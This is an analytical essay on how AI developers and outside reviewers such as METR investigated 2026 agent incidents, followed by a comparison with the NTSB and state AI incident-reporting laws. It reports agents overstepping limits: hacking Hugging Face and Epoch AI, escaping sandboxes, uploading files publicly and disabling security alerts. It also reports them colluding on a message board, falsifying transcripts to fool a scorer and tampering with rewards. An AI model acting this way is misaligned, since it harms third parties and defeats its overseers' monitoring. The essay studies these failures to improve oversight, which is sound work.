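In the fifth case, agents in separate training runs used an internal software repository as a message board, much as agents did before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI is concerned that an agent borrowing other agents' work gains computing power its developer did not give it. Shared answers also break the assumption, made in both training and testing, that runs are independent.

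In the last case, from April 2026, agents working together on a spreadsheet could not open one another's files, so one of them uploaded the spreadsheet to a public file-sharing site, although the task allowed only local files. OpenAI's expanded monitoring now classifies this kind of upload as P0, the highest priority. That seems right even though this case looks trivial, because the same violation would be far more serious with a confidential file.

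### Whether OpenAI has met its deadlines

No public evidence settles this. To check, an outsider would need the date staff flagged each case, the track OpenAI chose and the publication date.

OpenAI discovered the cryptocurrency case in September and disclosed it in mid-October, more than six business days later even if it found the case on the last day of September. It would have missed its deadline only if it had classed the case as ready for disclosure, which is unlikely because the case involved someone else's money.

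OpenAI has continued to publish. *How we measure alignment* mentions a later report about an agent that disabled security alerts. A user had told the agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and it thought this included the alerts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has admitted that disclosure has been slower than it would like. He blamed the volume of logs and the need to work with the organisations involved.

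Publication deadlines do not cover the time before anyone notices a problem. OpenAI took 22 days to discover the Astra summaries and ten to discover the use of exposed keys. One of the uploads happened in October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, and the public learned of it eleven months later. To shorten these delays, a developer has to search its records more often.

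### What OpenAI missed and what it changed

OpenAI checked the findings of its 38-page report on the Hugging Face attack with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike.

The company had at least two early chances to stop the agents, when staff noticed the message board in late May and when the server went down on 4 July. Its repairs after the outage removed the tools the agents were using, but the agents replaced them within days. The repairs did not change the impossible tasks that made cheating attractive or make the models less willing to cheat.

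OpenAI has since repaired the file system behind the spreadsheet case and switched off live internet access during training. The right test of the internet restriction is a network log, stored where agents can't edit it, with no unexpected outside connections over a long period. OpenAI does not appear to have published such a log. On 20 September, less than four weeks after the incident report, its most advanced model escaped its sandbox again, so the changes OpenAI had made by then were not enough.

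OpenAI's monitors found deception in 2.15% of the summaries they checked during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol and in 0.27% during the training of GPT-6 Astra, a newer model. This eightfold drop does not show which change helped, because the two models differ in many ways and the monitors miss some cases.

OpenAI has a method that could help test repairs. It removes identifying details from real conversations and has different models continue them from the same point, while another model simulates the results of any commands. Using the same conversations before and after a repair would keep differences between tasks from distorting the result.

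Fixes need to be checked in real use because models can often tell when they are being tested. OpenAI found that models that reason a lot about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The company found this somewhat surprising, since one might expect models to behave better when they think someone is watching. Tests can therefore make a fix look better or worse than it is.

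### Anthropic's changes of 31 August

Anthropic described its fixes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and had usually reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards.

When Anthropic's new monitor detects an escape attempt or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. To show that the monitor works, Anthropic would need to report how often it stops escape attempts its builders had never seen and how often it ends harmless runs by mistake. So far Anthropic has reported only that such monitors catch the incidents that prompted them.

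Anthropic adapted the monitor for use in training so that the model would not learn to evade it. The company could use a second monitor, which has no influence on training, to check whether this worked. If the first monitor's flags become rarer but the second's do not, the model has probably learned to evade the first.

**Stronger sandboxes.** Anthropic moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to better-isolated machines and had pre-release models look for ways out. It also searched recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox software to reach something outside. Models had used various configuration mistakes, but without compromising outside systems. This is good evidence that the software works, but its configuration still needs attention, because a configuration mistake caused the July incidents. No figure is given for how many deliberate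 escape attempts succeeded before and after the move.

Anthropic's evaluation partners must by default run hacking tests without internet access and check before each evaluation that access is blocked. They should have the model try to break out of the test environment under close supervision, confirm that the task has a solution, and tell the model what is off limits. Anthropic wants boundaries written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") because a claim about the environment may turn out to be false.

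Anthropic's later experiments support setting clear boundaries, although a reminder lost much of its effect within a few turns. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic added in October that Mythos 5 was very hard to divert from its attack in the AI Security Institute's test, even when told it was dealing with real developers. Partners should therefore rely more on sealed sandboxes and monitors that can end a run. Anthropic has asked partners to commit to the rules but has published no checks on whether they follow them. Unannounced inspections and partners' network logs would provide evidence of whether they do.

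Much of the work to clean up training came before the incidents. In February Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. In April it stopped changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and reinstated those only once they were fixed. Some faulty environments stayed in use too long because staff had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

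To test whether such faults matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Its behavior had been much less extreme before this training.

This experiment is the strongest evidence in the post because Anthropic changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. But it used a higher concentration of bad environments than normal training does, so it can't show how much the clean-up improved a normally trained model. To estimate that, Anthropic could have people who did not approve the current environments inspect a random sample of them, and publish the share that still allow cheating.

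### How long a repair has to hold

A short period without incidents after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. If a fault causes an incident in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when *n* is roughly 3/*p*. Anthropic's July search found incidents in about one run in 23,500. At that rate, the company would need about 70,000 similar runs without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all. The number needed is probably higher, because most of the incidents occurred in attempts at the same exercise.

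A sealed sandbox could produce a period without incidents even if the model behaved as recklessly as before, so developers should count failed attempts as well as successful ones.

Safety reviews should also count incidents by when they happened, not when they were disclosed. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. The model submitted the tip on 18 July, before the August repairs, so the case can't be used to judge whether they worked.

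### Blameless post-mortems

A post-mortem is a written account of a failure and its causes. Software engineers commonly use blameless post-mortems, in which nobody is punished for an honest error. Reviewers describe what people did and knew at the time, and look for the conditions that made a mistake easy.

An engineer who misread an alert may be the only person who knows why it looked normal, and will say less if the answer could get them fired. People also have to be willing to report events that did no harm. Ezell and colleagues note that reporting systems in aviation and healthcare collect near misses as well as accidents, which lets investigators study patterns across many cases.

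The objection to a blameless account is that it can hide who was responsible. OpenAI told Axios that its incidents came from insufficient security controls and from models advancing faster than it had expected, according to Asianet Newsable. Both explanations may be true, but neither identifies a decision, such as the one to resume the evaluations after the outage of 4 July. Similarly, someone at Anthropic set a pace that produced training environments faster than the company could vet them.

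A review can protect people who report honestly while still recording which office made each important decision, when, and on what information. The protection shouldn't cover anyone who hid evidence or knowingly overrode a warning.

Staff also have to find the review process credible. Thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and argued that the industry's problem lies more in its culture than in any specific rule. If he is right, a form for flagging incidents will achieve little until employees see managers act on the reports.

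### When both sides publish

In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI benchmarks. In *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, Epoch AI describes three events in which agents probed the site and impersonated the organisation's staff, and reports that the agents accessed no private data.

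*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) adds that the agents tried to inject commands into the site's database. Trajectory twice redirected them to a local copy of the site, but both times they worked out that it was a copy and found their way back to the real one.

Both organisations published accounts on the same day in November. Epoch could check its own systems for signs of a data breach, and readers have more reason to trust the result from Epoch, the target, than from Trajectory, the tester. Only Trajectory could explain its instructions to the agents and how oversight had lapsed when a manager went on medical leave. The manager did nothing wrong, so a blameless account should focus on why nobody else was watching.

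Epoch proposed that such tests require, at minimum, informed consent beforehand, active monitoring during the test and full reporting afterwards. Anthropic's August rules would have ruled out an impossible task with live internet access, but they cover hacking evaluations, and Epoch describes this test as an alignment evaluation. Developers should apply such rules to any test in which an agent might reach the internet.

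Neely argues that each side was candid because it knew the other would publish. He accepts that two reports are weak evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. This pressure to be candid also disappears when the victim doesn't know about the attack, as in at least two of Anthropic's cases, or prefers to stay anonymous. OpenAI largely lets the affected organisations decide whether to be named.

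A second account can also complicate the first. Irregular, the partner that built Anthropic's tests, explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it normally checks whether a fictional company name belongs to a real company, but missed an obscure website. It adds that the instructions gave the model the internal network addresses of its target, which makes it harder to excuse the attack on the real company as the model's confusion. But Irregular has an interest in that reading, just as Anthropic had an interest in blaming the test. Readers could judge between them more easily if they could see the full instructions.

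## Internal and external reviewers

Anyone who built or ran a failed system, as Irregular and Anthropic did, has a stake in how the failure is explained. Outside reviewers have no such stake, but they start with less knowledge and usually need the developer's permission to see the records. The main kinds of reviewer compare roughly as follows.

| Reviewer | Access | Independence | Skill | Speed |
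|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team involved | Complete, including memories of who decided what | Very low | Knows the system best | Hours to days |
| A separate internal team | Nearly complete if managers support it | Low, because it has the same employer | High, after a briefing | Days to weeks |
| An AI model set to check a report | Whatever records the developer connects | Low if the developer built the model | Reads fast, judges unevenly | Minutes to hours |
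| A paid auditor | Depends on the contract | Moderate, because the client chooses the firm | Strong on security, less tested on model behaviour | Weeks |
| An unpaid outside body | Depends on the agreement | Moderate, because it needs the developer's goodwill | High, but in very few people | Weeks to months |
| A state investigator | Can be compulsory | High towards the company, less so towards politicians | Often has to borrow experts | Months to years |

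### Reviewers inside the company

A developer's own staff have to respond first because nobody else can. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it began its search, after staff found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. OpenAI reports that it identified other organisations whose publicly exposed credentials its agents had used in the Hugging Face attack. Those organisations needed to be told quickly, and an outside team would first have had to become familiar with the records.

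The people closest to a failure are less reliable judges of what caused it, as Anthropic's July explanation showed. But Anthropic's own staff corrected that explanation in September, so an internal team can change its mind when it runs better experiments.

A separate internal team can ask blunter questions than the people who ran the test, especially if it reports to the board instead of the executive in charge of testing. But it still can't easily publish something its employer dislikes. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, may request an outside review of the company's risk reports but had not done so for the August 2026 report, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

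Anthropic had Mythos 5 check that report against internal records. According to The Next Web, it asked the model whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model began its review by declaring a conflict of interest, since it was a Claude model judging Anthropic's work. Asking about over-redaction was a good idea because nobody can judge that from the public version alone, and a 24-minute check is quick enough to repeat for every draft. But Anthropic chose the model, the question and the records, and it could have withheld the answer. AI readers also tend to be lenient towards the agents they read about, so a finding of no problems would have been much weaker evidence than the three criticisms Mythos 5 made.

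A company can also pay for an outside opinion. OpenAI had CrowdStrike check its findings on the Hugging Face attack. After attackers stole one of METR's access keys in March 2026, METR had its security consultant, Calif, confirm its findings and make a separate assessment (METR, 2026). The client's control is a greater concern than the payment, because the client can choose the firm, restrict the questions and hire someone else next time. Payment alone doesn't make a review worthless, since companies also pay the accountants who audit their books. An unpaid reviewer can face similar restrictions, as METR did at OpenAI.

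### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit research organisation, carried out the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July 2026, eight days after the company announced that its agents were responsible, and started work on its premises that evening.

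The original plan allowed two days. Wijk and colleagues then gave OpenAI a report that raised questions about how the company had assembled the data, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. In a second report, they pointed out that the data were incomplete. OpenAI invited them again on 15 and 16 August and supplied a much fuller set of transcripts.

OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July. By OpenAI's account, a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the package server that agents used as a message board, on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts, however, dated from 7 July or later.

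The agreement covered seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had published the day before about what the agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out METR's questions about whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's investigation and repairs.

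These exclusions stopped the investigators from following promising leads. An OpenAI researcher told them that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many accepted assignments from strangers on the message board, but the investigators could not look into this. They also thought that OpenAI's cybersecurity filters, which the company had switched off for the test, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but could not assess this.

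The investigators also could not run the model behind about 95% of the activity, which OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it. Without the model, the investigators could not do the kind of edited reruns that later overturned Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset, although they spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers.

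OpenAI had a contractual right to remove any non-public information from the outside report before publication. METR kept the right to outline the scope and terms of the work, and the report opens with a statement on whether OpenAI removed anything else that mattered to the conclusions. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

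OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. They admit that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't know what they would have emphasised without this concern.

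METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, though it accepted the free computing credits.

The repeat visits let the investigators correct mistakes as well as fill gaps. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project, but it was the name of an agent. They could no longer consult the records after leaving the premises. The report describes an agent that agreed to an experiment likely to ruin its own task, and the investigators say they are not sure the agent went through with it.

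### What the outside report added

The investigators' analysis is 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It was published alongside OpenAI's technical report, but neither verifies the other. OpenAI drew on the work of Wijk and colleagues, but they did not see the company's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* credits the investigators' analysis with new details about how the agents communicated.

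In July, OpenAI had said the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the program that scored their work operated, so that they could fool it. They had AI models label the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. When each agent was assigned one main motive, it was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

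The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the motives overlap, so the figures qualify OpenAI's account more than they refute it. The difference matters when choosing a fix, because better protection for the answers would do little to stop an agent that already has an answer and wants to appear to have worked it out honestly.

The report also shows how organised the agents were. One agent took over research from the message board's founder, an agent with the same task, and began directing others. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. It appointed recruiters, which persuaded agents with little computing budget left to risk failing their own tasks so that the rest could learn how the scorer worked.

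More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours quickly joined the attack. None tried to alert a human. A few held back in smaller ways. One agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, meaning manipulating people to gain access. It was apparently the same agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and later devised the first attack on the company's servers.

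OpenAI had asked whether the benchmark contributed, and the investigators found that it had. Its creators estimate that agents cannot exploit about 30–40% of its target programs in the intended way, and an agent with an impossible task has a strong reason to look for a way to cheat. The question was fair, but it was also the one most likely to shift some of the blame away from OpenAI's models, although OpenAI had chosen the benchmark and run it with the filters off.

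### Whether the investigation was independent

Mother Jones and other critics doubted that the assessment was independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates and approved the questions, could cut the text, and would decide whether to invite METR back after the next incident. The critics argued that no other industry would call this independent, and that the arrangement let OpenAI claim credit for outside scrutiny while avoiding most of it.

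Some critics also blamed the investigators, arguing that METR should have insisted on records from before the period under review and withdrawn publicly if OpenAI refused. Others objected to using GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. They argued that this method would fail in the case that matters most, when models deliberately cover for one another.

METR's defenders can point out that OpenAI allowed two return visits it had not originally promised, which gave the investigators far more complete data. METR was also not paid, and the report describes its own limits at length, including the missing period and the unreliable AI readers.

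The critics are right that "independent" is too strong a word for an investigation whose subject approves the questions. The return visits show that OpenAI cooperated, but it could have refused, and turning down a fee doesn't make an investigator independent if it still needs permission to enter. The case for withdrawing is weaker. If METR had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of the motive and might never have learned that agents had falsified some of the transcripts. METR could have stayed and made the same protest by listing the records it had not seen at the top of its summary.

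### METR's agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic offered broader terms when it engaged METR to investigate its four incidents. According to a Reuters report of 9 September 2026, published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, METR would receive transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees would be free to share confidential information. The agreement was to run for eight weeks, extendable by mutual consent.

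With the wider set of transcripts, METR can look for earlier signs of the behaviour and for similar cases that Anthropic missed. The terms at OpenAI ruled out both. Permission for staff to talk is just as useful, because transcripts are unlikely to explain why a sandbox was open for months without anyone noticing. An engineer who could explain it is more likely to talk if doing so doesn't breach a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic still keeps some control, because METR cannot extend the work without its consent.

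METR appears not to have published its report on these incidents by late November. Eight weeks from the announcement was 4 November. METR's *Updates* page did not list the report on 23 November, but this is weak evidence because the page also omits the Hugging Face report. The two sides may have extended the work or may still be discussing redactions. Future agreements should set a date by which the investigator will either publish or explain the delay, because otherwise outsiders cannot tell whether an investigation is being careful or has stalled.

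### Deep access and heavy redaction

METR did publish a different study of Anthropic on 5 November, about how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this study is separate from the hacking investigation. The study is the best available example of what happens when a reviewer sees a great deal but can publish only some of it.

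Anthropic had set a threshold for AI speeding up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached it, and invited METR to examine the claim. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR spent 11 weeks on the work. It received a private version of the risk report, test scores for unreleased models, and data on training and staff surveys, and it held about 15 interviews. METR staff also met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring how much AI speeds up research.

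METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but METR thinks it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who described the review as her colleagues' work, went further, saying that on her reading the company had crossed it. METR had access to the internal evidence and reached a less reassuring conclusion than the one Anthropic had published, though it did not accuse Anthropic of understating the acceleration.

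Outsiders would have struggled to reach that view from public evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Peter Wildeford, who argues that the speed-up is visible only when one counts Anthropic's unreleased models.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to a German translation of METR's summary, published by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, the company wanted to take out confidential information that could help other AI developers advance. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, to say that Anthropic had used its redaction right, and to explain whether its findings depended on the removed evidence. The summary includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

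Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable, because any competitor would value an account of what makes its research faster. But the evidence was open to several interpretations, as METR acknowledges, and the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than it should for a question this serious. Readers also can't tell whether a redaction protects a technique or avoids embarrassment. A second reviewer could check this against the full text, which Thezvi suggests Congress should subpoena.

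Redaction is less damaging than a veto over publication. Anthropic could have blocked publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a fairly light review based entirely on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if a company did block a review, readers would probably never learn that it existed, and the published reviews would look more favourable than the full set. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future.

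In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Its publication is some reassurance that unwelcome reviews can reach the public. This may be partly because Anthropic shares material that lets METR check the company's reasoning. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what was withheld from the public.

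### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the usual model for a stronger investigator. This federal agency investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. It is outside the Department of Transportation, so it can criticise the department's regulators.

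After a major crash, the NTSB sends a team led by an investigator-in-charge, who divides the work among specialist groups for subjects such as engines, flight recorders and maintenance records. The agency has only a few hundred staff and cannot employ an expert on every aircraft, so it invites organisations with relevant technical knowledge to join the investigation as parties. For an airline crash, these usually include the airline, the aircraft's manufacturer and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration takes part by law.

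The parties' engineers help gather and check the facts under the NTSB's direction. The parties cannot send lawyers or insurers to represent them. The parties may submit proposed findings at the end, but the agency's staff do the analysis and the board members vote on the probable cause. The NTSB also controls what the parties say in public during the investigation. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California because the company had released information before the agency had checked it.

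The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month that gives facts but no cause. The final report often takes one to two years. The agency cannot fine anyone or change a regulation. It issues recommendations, and the Department of Transportation must respond formally to those addressed to it.

METR can also make recommendations, and it relied on OpenAI's researchers much as the NTSB relies on a manufacturer's engineers. But it lacks the powers that keep the NTSB in charge of those engineers. The NTSB can enter an accident site, inspect records and equipment, and subpoena witnesses and documents. It sets its own questions and dates, and no company can veto its report. It can even disclose trade secrets when public safety requires it, normally after hearing the company's objections. In the OpenAI investigation, OpenAI itself made most of these decisions.

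METR could use some of the NTSB's methods without new powers. It could ask that the victim and the evaluation partner take part alongside the developer. Hugging Face's engineers knew what had happened on their servers, and Irregular knew how it had built Anthropic's tests. Each party would have reason to challenge a convenient account from the others. METR could also publish the established facts after a month and its findings on the cause later.

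The comparison has limits. People notice when an aircraft crashes, but at least two organisations did not notice when Anthropic's models broke into their systems. An agency that waited for accident reports would never have heard of those cases, so someone would still have to search the transcripts. Investigators can also examine an aircraft without its manufacturer's permission, but nobody can rerun a private model unless its developer provides it or is legally required to.

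### Audit grades and embedded evaluators

Outside reviews would be easier to compare if each carried a grade for how much it could prove. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed such a scale in *Frontier AI Auditing*, with four "AI assurance levels". Auditors at the lowest level examine particular systems for a limited time, while those at the highest continuously verify a company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

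The Hugging Face investigation would rank low on any scale of this kind. OpenAI attested that the transcripts it supplied were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction, but they could not search the company's systems to confirm this. METR had far deeper access for its November study, but a single grade for that study could mislead because METR saw much more than its readers did. A better label would give one grade for the evidence the auditor examined and another for the evidence the public can check.

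Longer access should also improve the work itself. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer for an extended period with access close to that of an employee. Anthropic has begun to grant some outside researchers this kind of access, and METR's experience suggests that it is useful. A METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents, and one employee each from METR and Redwood did the same at OpenAI that autumn. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. During the November study, METR changed its view of what might slow Anthropic's progress several times as more detailed data arrived, whereas a team with only two days would have had to publish the view it held at that point.

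An embedded evaluator could also request evidence before it disappears. An evaluator on site in early July might have asked for a copy of the agents' earlier message board before OpenAI's rebuild erased it.

Embedded evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may start to share the staff's assumptions, and may not want to embarrass colleagues they like. Rotating evaluators regularly would help. A rule that different people investigate serious incidents would also help, because an evaluator who had approved the failed control would otherwise be reviewing their own work.

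### A small and exposed profession

Different people may be hard to find. In about six weeks from late September 2026, METR published a pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5, Senate testimony on agent incidents, two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report and its test of OpenAI's monitoring. Its investigation of Anthropic's incidents was due to run for much of the same period. Money does not seem to be the main constraint, as METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. An incident investigator needs to understand model training and computer security and be able to judge the work of unreliable AI readers. Developers hire many of the people with those skills. Even for the Hugging Face investigation, METR filled one of the three places from another organisation.

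Relying on one small group carries risks. METR tests developers' monitoring, reviews their risk reports and investigates their incidents, so it may eventually have to explain why a monitoring system it had tested failed to raise an alarm. If METR and a developer stopped working together after a dispute, few other groups could take over quickly. Developers could help by paying into a common fund to train investigators, as long as someone else decided whom to train and where to send them.

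An outside investigator also has to protect what it learns. METR sorts its data into four categories, from published results to highly sensitive information such as training methods, release dates and internal incidents. A thief who broke into METR might obtain secrets from several competing developers.

In March 2026, attackers found an agent dashboard that a METR researcher had put online with a flaw that silently disabled its login check. They prompted an agent to reveal its access key and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 of credits that a developer had given METR to run public models. METR did not notice at first because its own tests often use enormous amounts of computing and the free credits had no spending limit.

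In May, a group that may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's systems for weak points and tried to trick its staff. At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database through its public transcript viewer. The database was supposed to contain only less sensitive material, but some data from restricted models had got in. The attackers tested that entry point but apparently did not find the flaw, which an independent security researcher then reported. METR believes nobody took sensitive data in either case and treats both as near misses. It has since hired a head of security and separated its public services from its internal systems.

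METR must also check its own evaluations for the kind of failure it investigates elsewhere. An initial scan found no evidence that agents had attacked third parties during these evaluations.

These near misses give developers a reason to keep their most sensitive records on their own premises, as OpenAI did. But investigators who have left cannot recheck a finding unless the developer invites them back, as OpenAI chose to do. A developer could reduce this problem by keeping a sealed copy of everything the investigators used and guaranteeing them access until the final report is out.

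## Whether reviews should be required by law

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves whether to search their records and whether to give METR access. A legislature could instead impose any of four duties on developers: to report incidents they know about, to look for incidents they don't know about, to admit an outside investigator, and to fix the causes. Existing laws mostly require reporting, and no American law expressly requires a developer to review old transcripts.

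### What each law requires

California acted first. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The law covers four situations:

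- Someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Tests designed to elicit this behaviour don't count.

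A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework, which must describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. If a company's framework included a promise to search past transcripts, California could enforce it, but the company decides whether to make that promise. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these documents.

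A dispute from February 2026 shows how hard such promises can be to enforce. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied it and said the relevant language in its framework was ambiguous. State officials would not confirm or deny that they were investigating.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. LegiPlex (2026), a service that tracks legislation, dates the final version to 27 March 2026. The text introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026) defines a critical safety incident as California does but allows only 72 hours to report one. This period starts when the developer decides that an incident has occurred or when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has, whichever comes first. A company therefore can't gain time by delaying that decision. The Act also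 created an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which may write further rules, including on what a developer must disclose after an incident. That office could probably demand more detailed accounts of causes without a new law.

Illinois copied the definition and the 72-hour deadline in SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Unlike the other two states, it also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe this as an audit of compliance with the whole Act. But under the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks compliance only with the section on the framework and the company's published reports. The duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor would check whether a company followed its own procedure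 for identifying incidents, but might never check how many incidents it had missed.

The Illinois auditor does get strong access rights. The developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published, and may not tie payment to the result. The developer can still restrict note-taking and make the auditor work on its premises. This resembles METR's position at OpenAI, except that the law guarantees the auditor's access.

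The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can then demand changes, but it doesn't have to. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the research organisation GovAI in September 2026, points out that EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine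 sharing of the lessons.

| Law | Report known incidents | Look for unknown ones | Admit outsiders | Fix causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Within 15 days | Only if the company's framework promises it | No | Only if the framework promises it |
| New York, RAISE Act | Within 72 hours, from 2027 | As in California, but the regulator can add rules | No | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Within 72 hours, from 2027 | As in California, from 2028 | Yearly auditor, from 2028 | Auditor can only recommend |
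| EU, AI Act and code | Within 2 to 15 days under the code | General monitoring, with no explicit duty to reread old records | If the Commission decides to evaluate | If the Commission demands it |

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In California and New York, only developers above the revenue threshold face these penalties. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, but neither law imposes a civil penalty if they don't.

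### The Hugging Face attack under these laws

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quotes a spokesperson for the office as saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

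Snow was clearly right about most of the definition. Nobody was hurt, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The clause on deceptive models is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts to fool the program they thought would score them, which looks like a deceptive technique aimed at a developer's monitoring. They did this during a test, but it was a test of hacking, and the law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception. It is still unclear whether the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and SB 53 gives no criteria for deciding that.

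Snow also spoke before the outside investigators found the falsified transcripts, which they did only with the fuller data OpenAI gave them in mid-August. That alone may be reason to reconsider his judgement.

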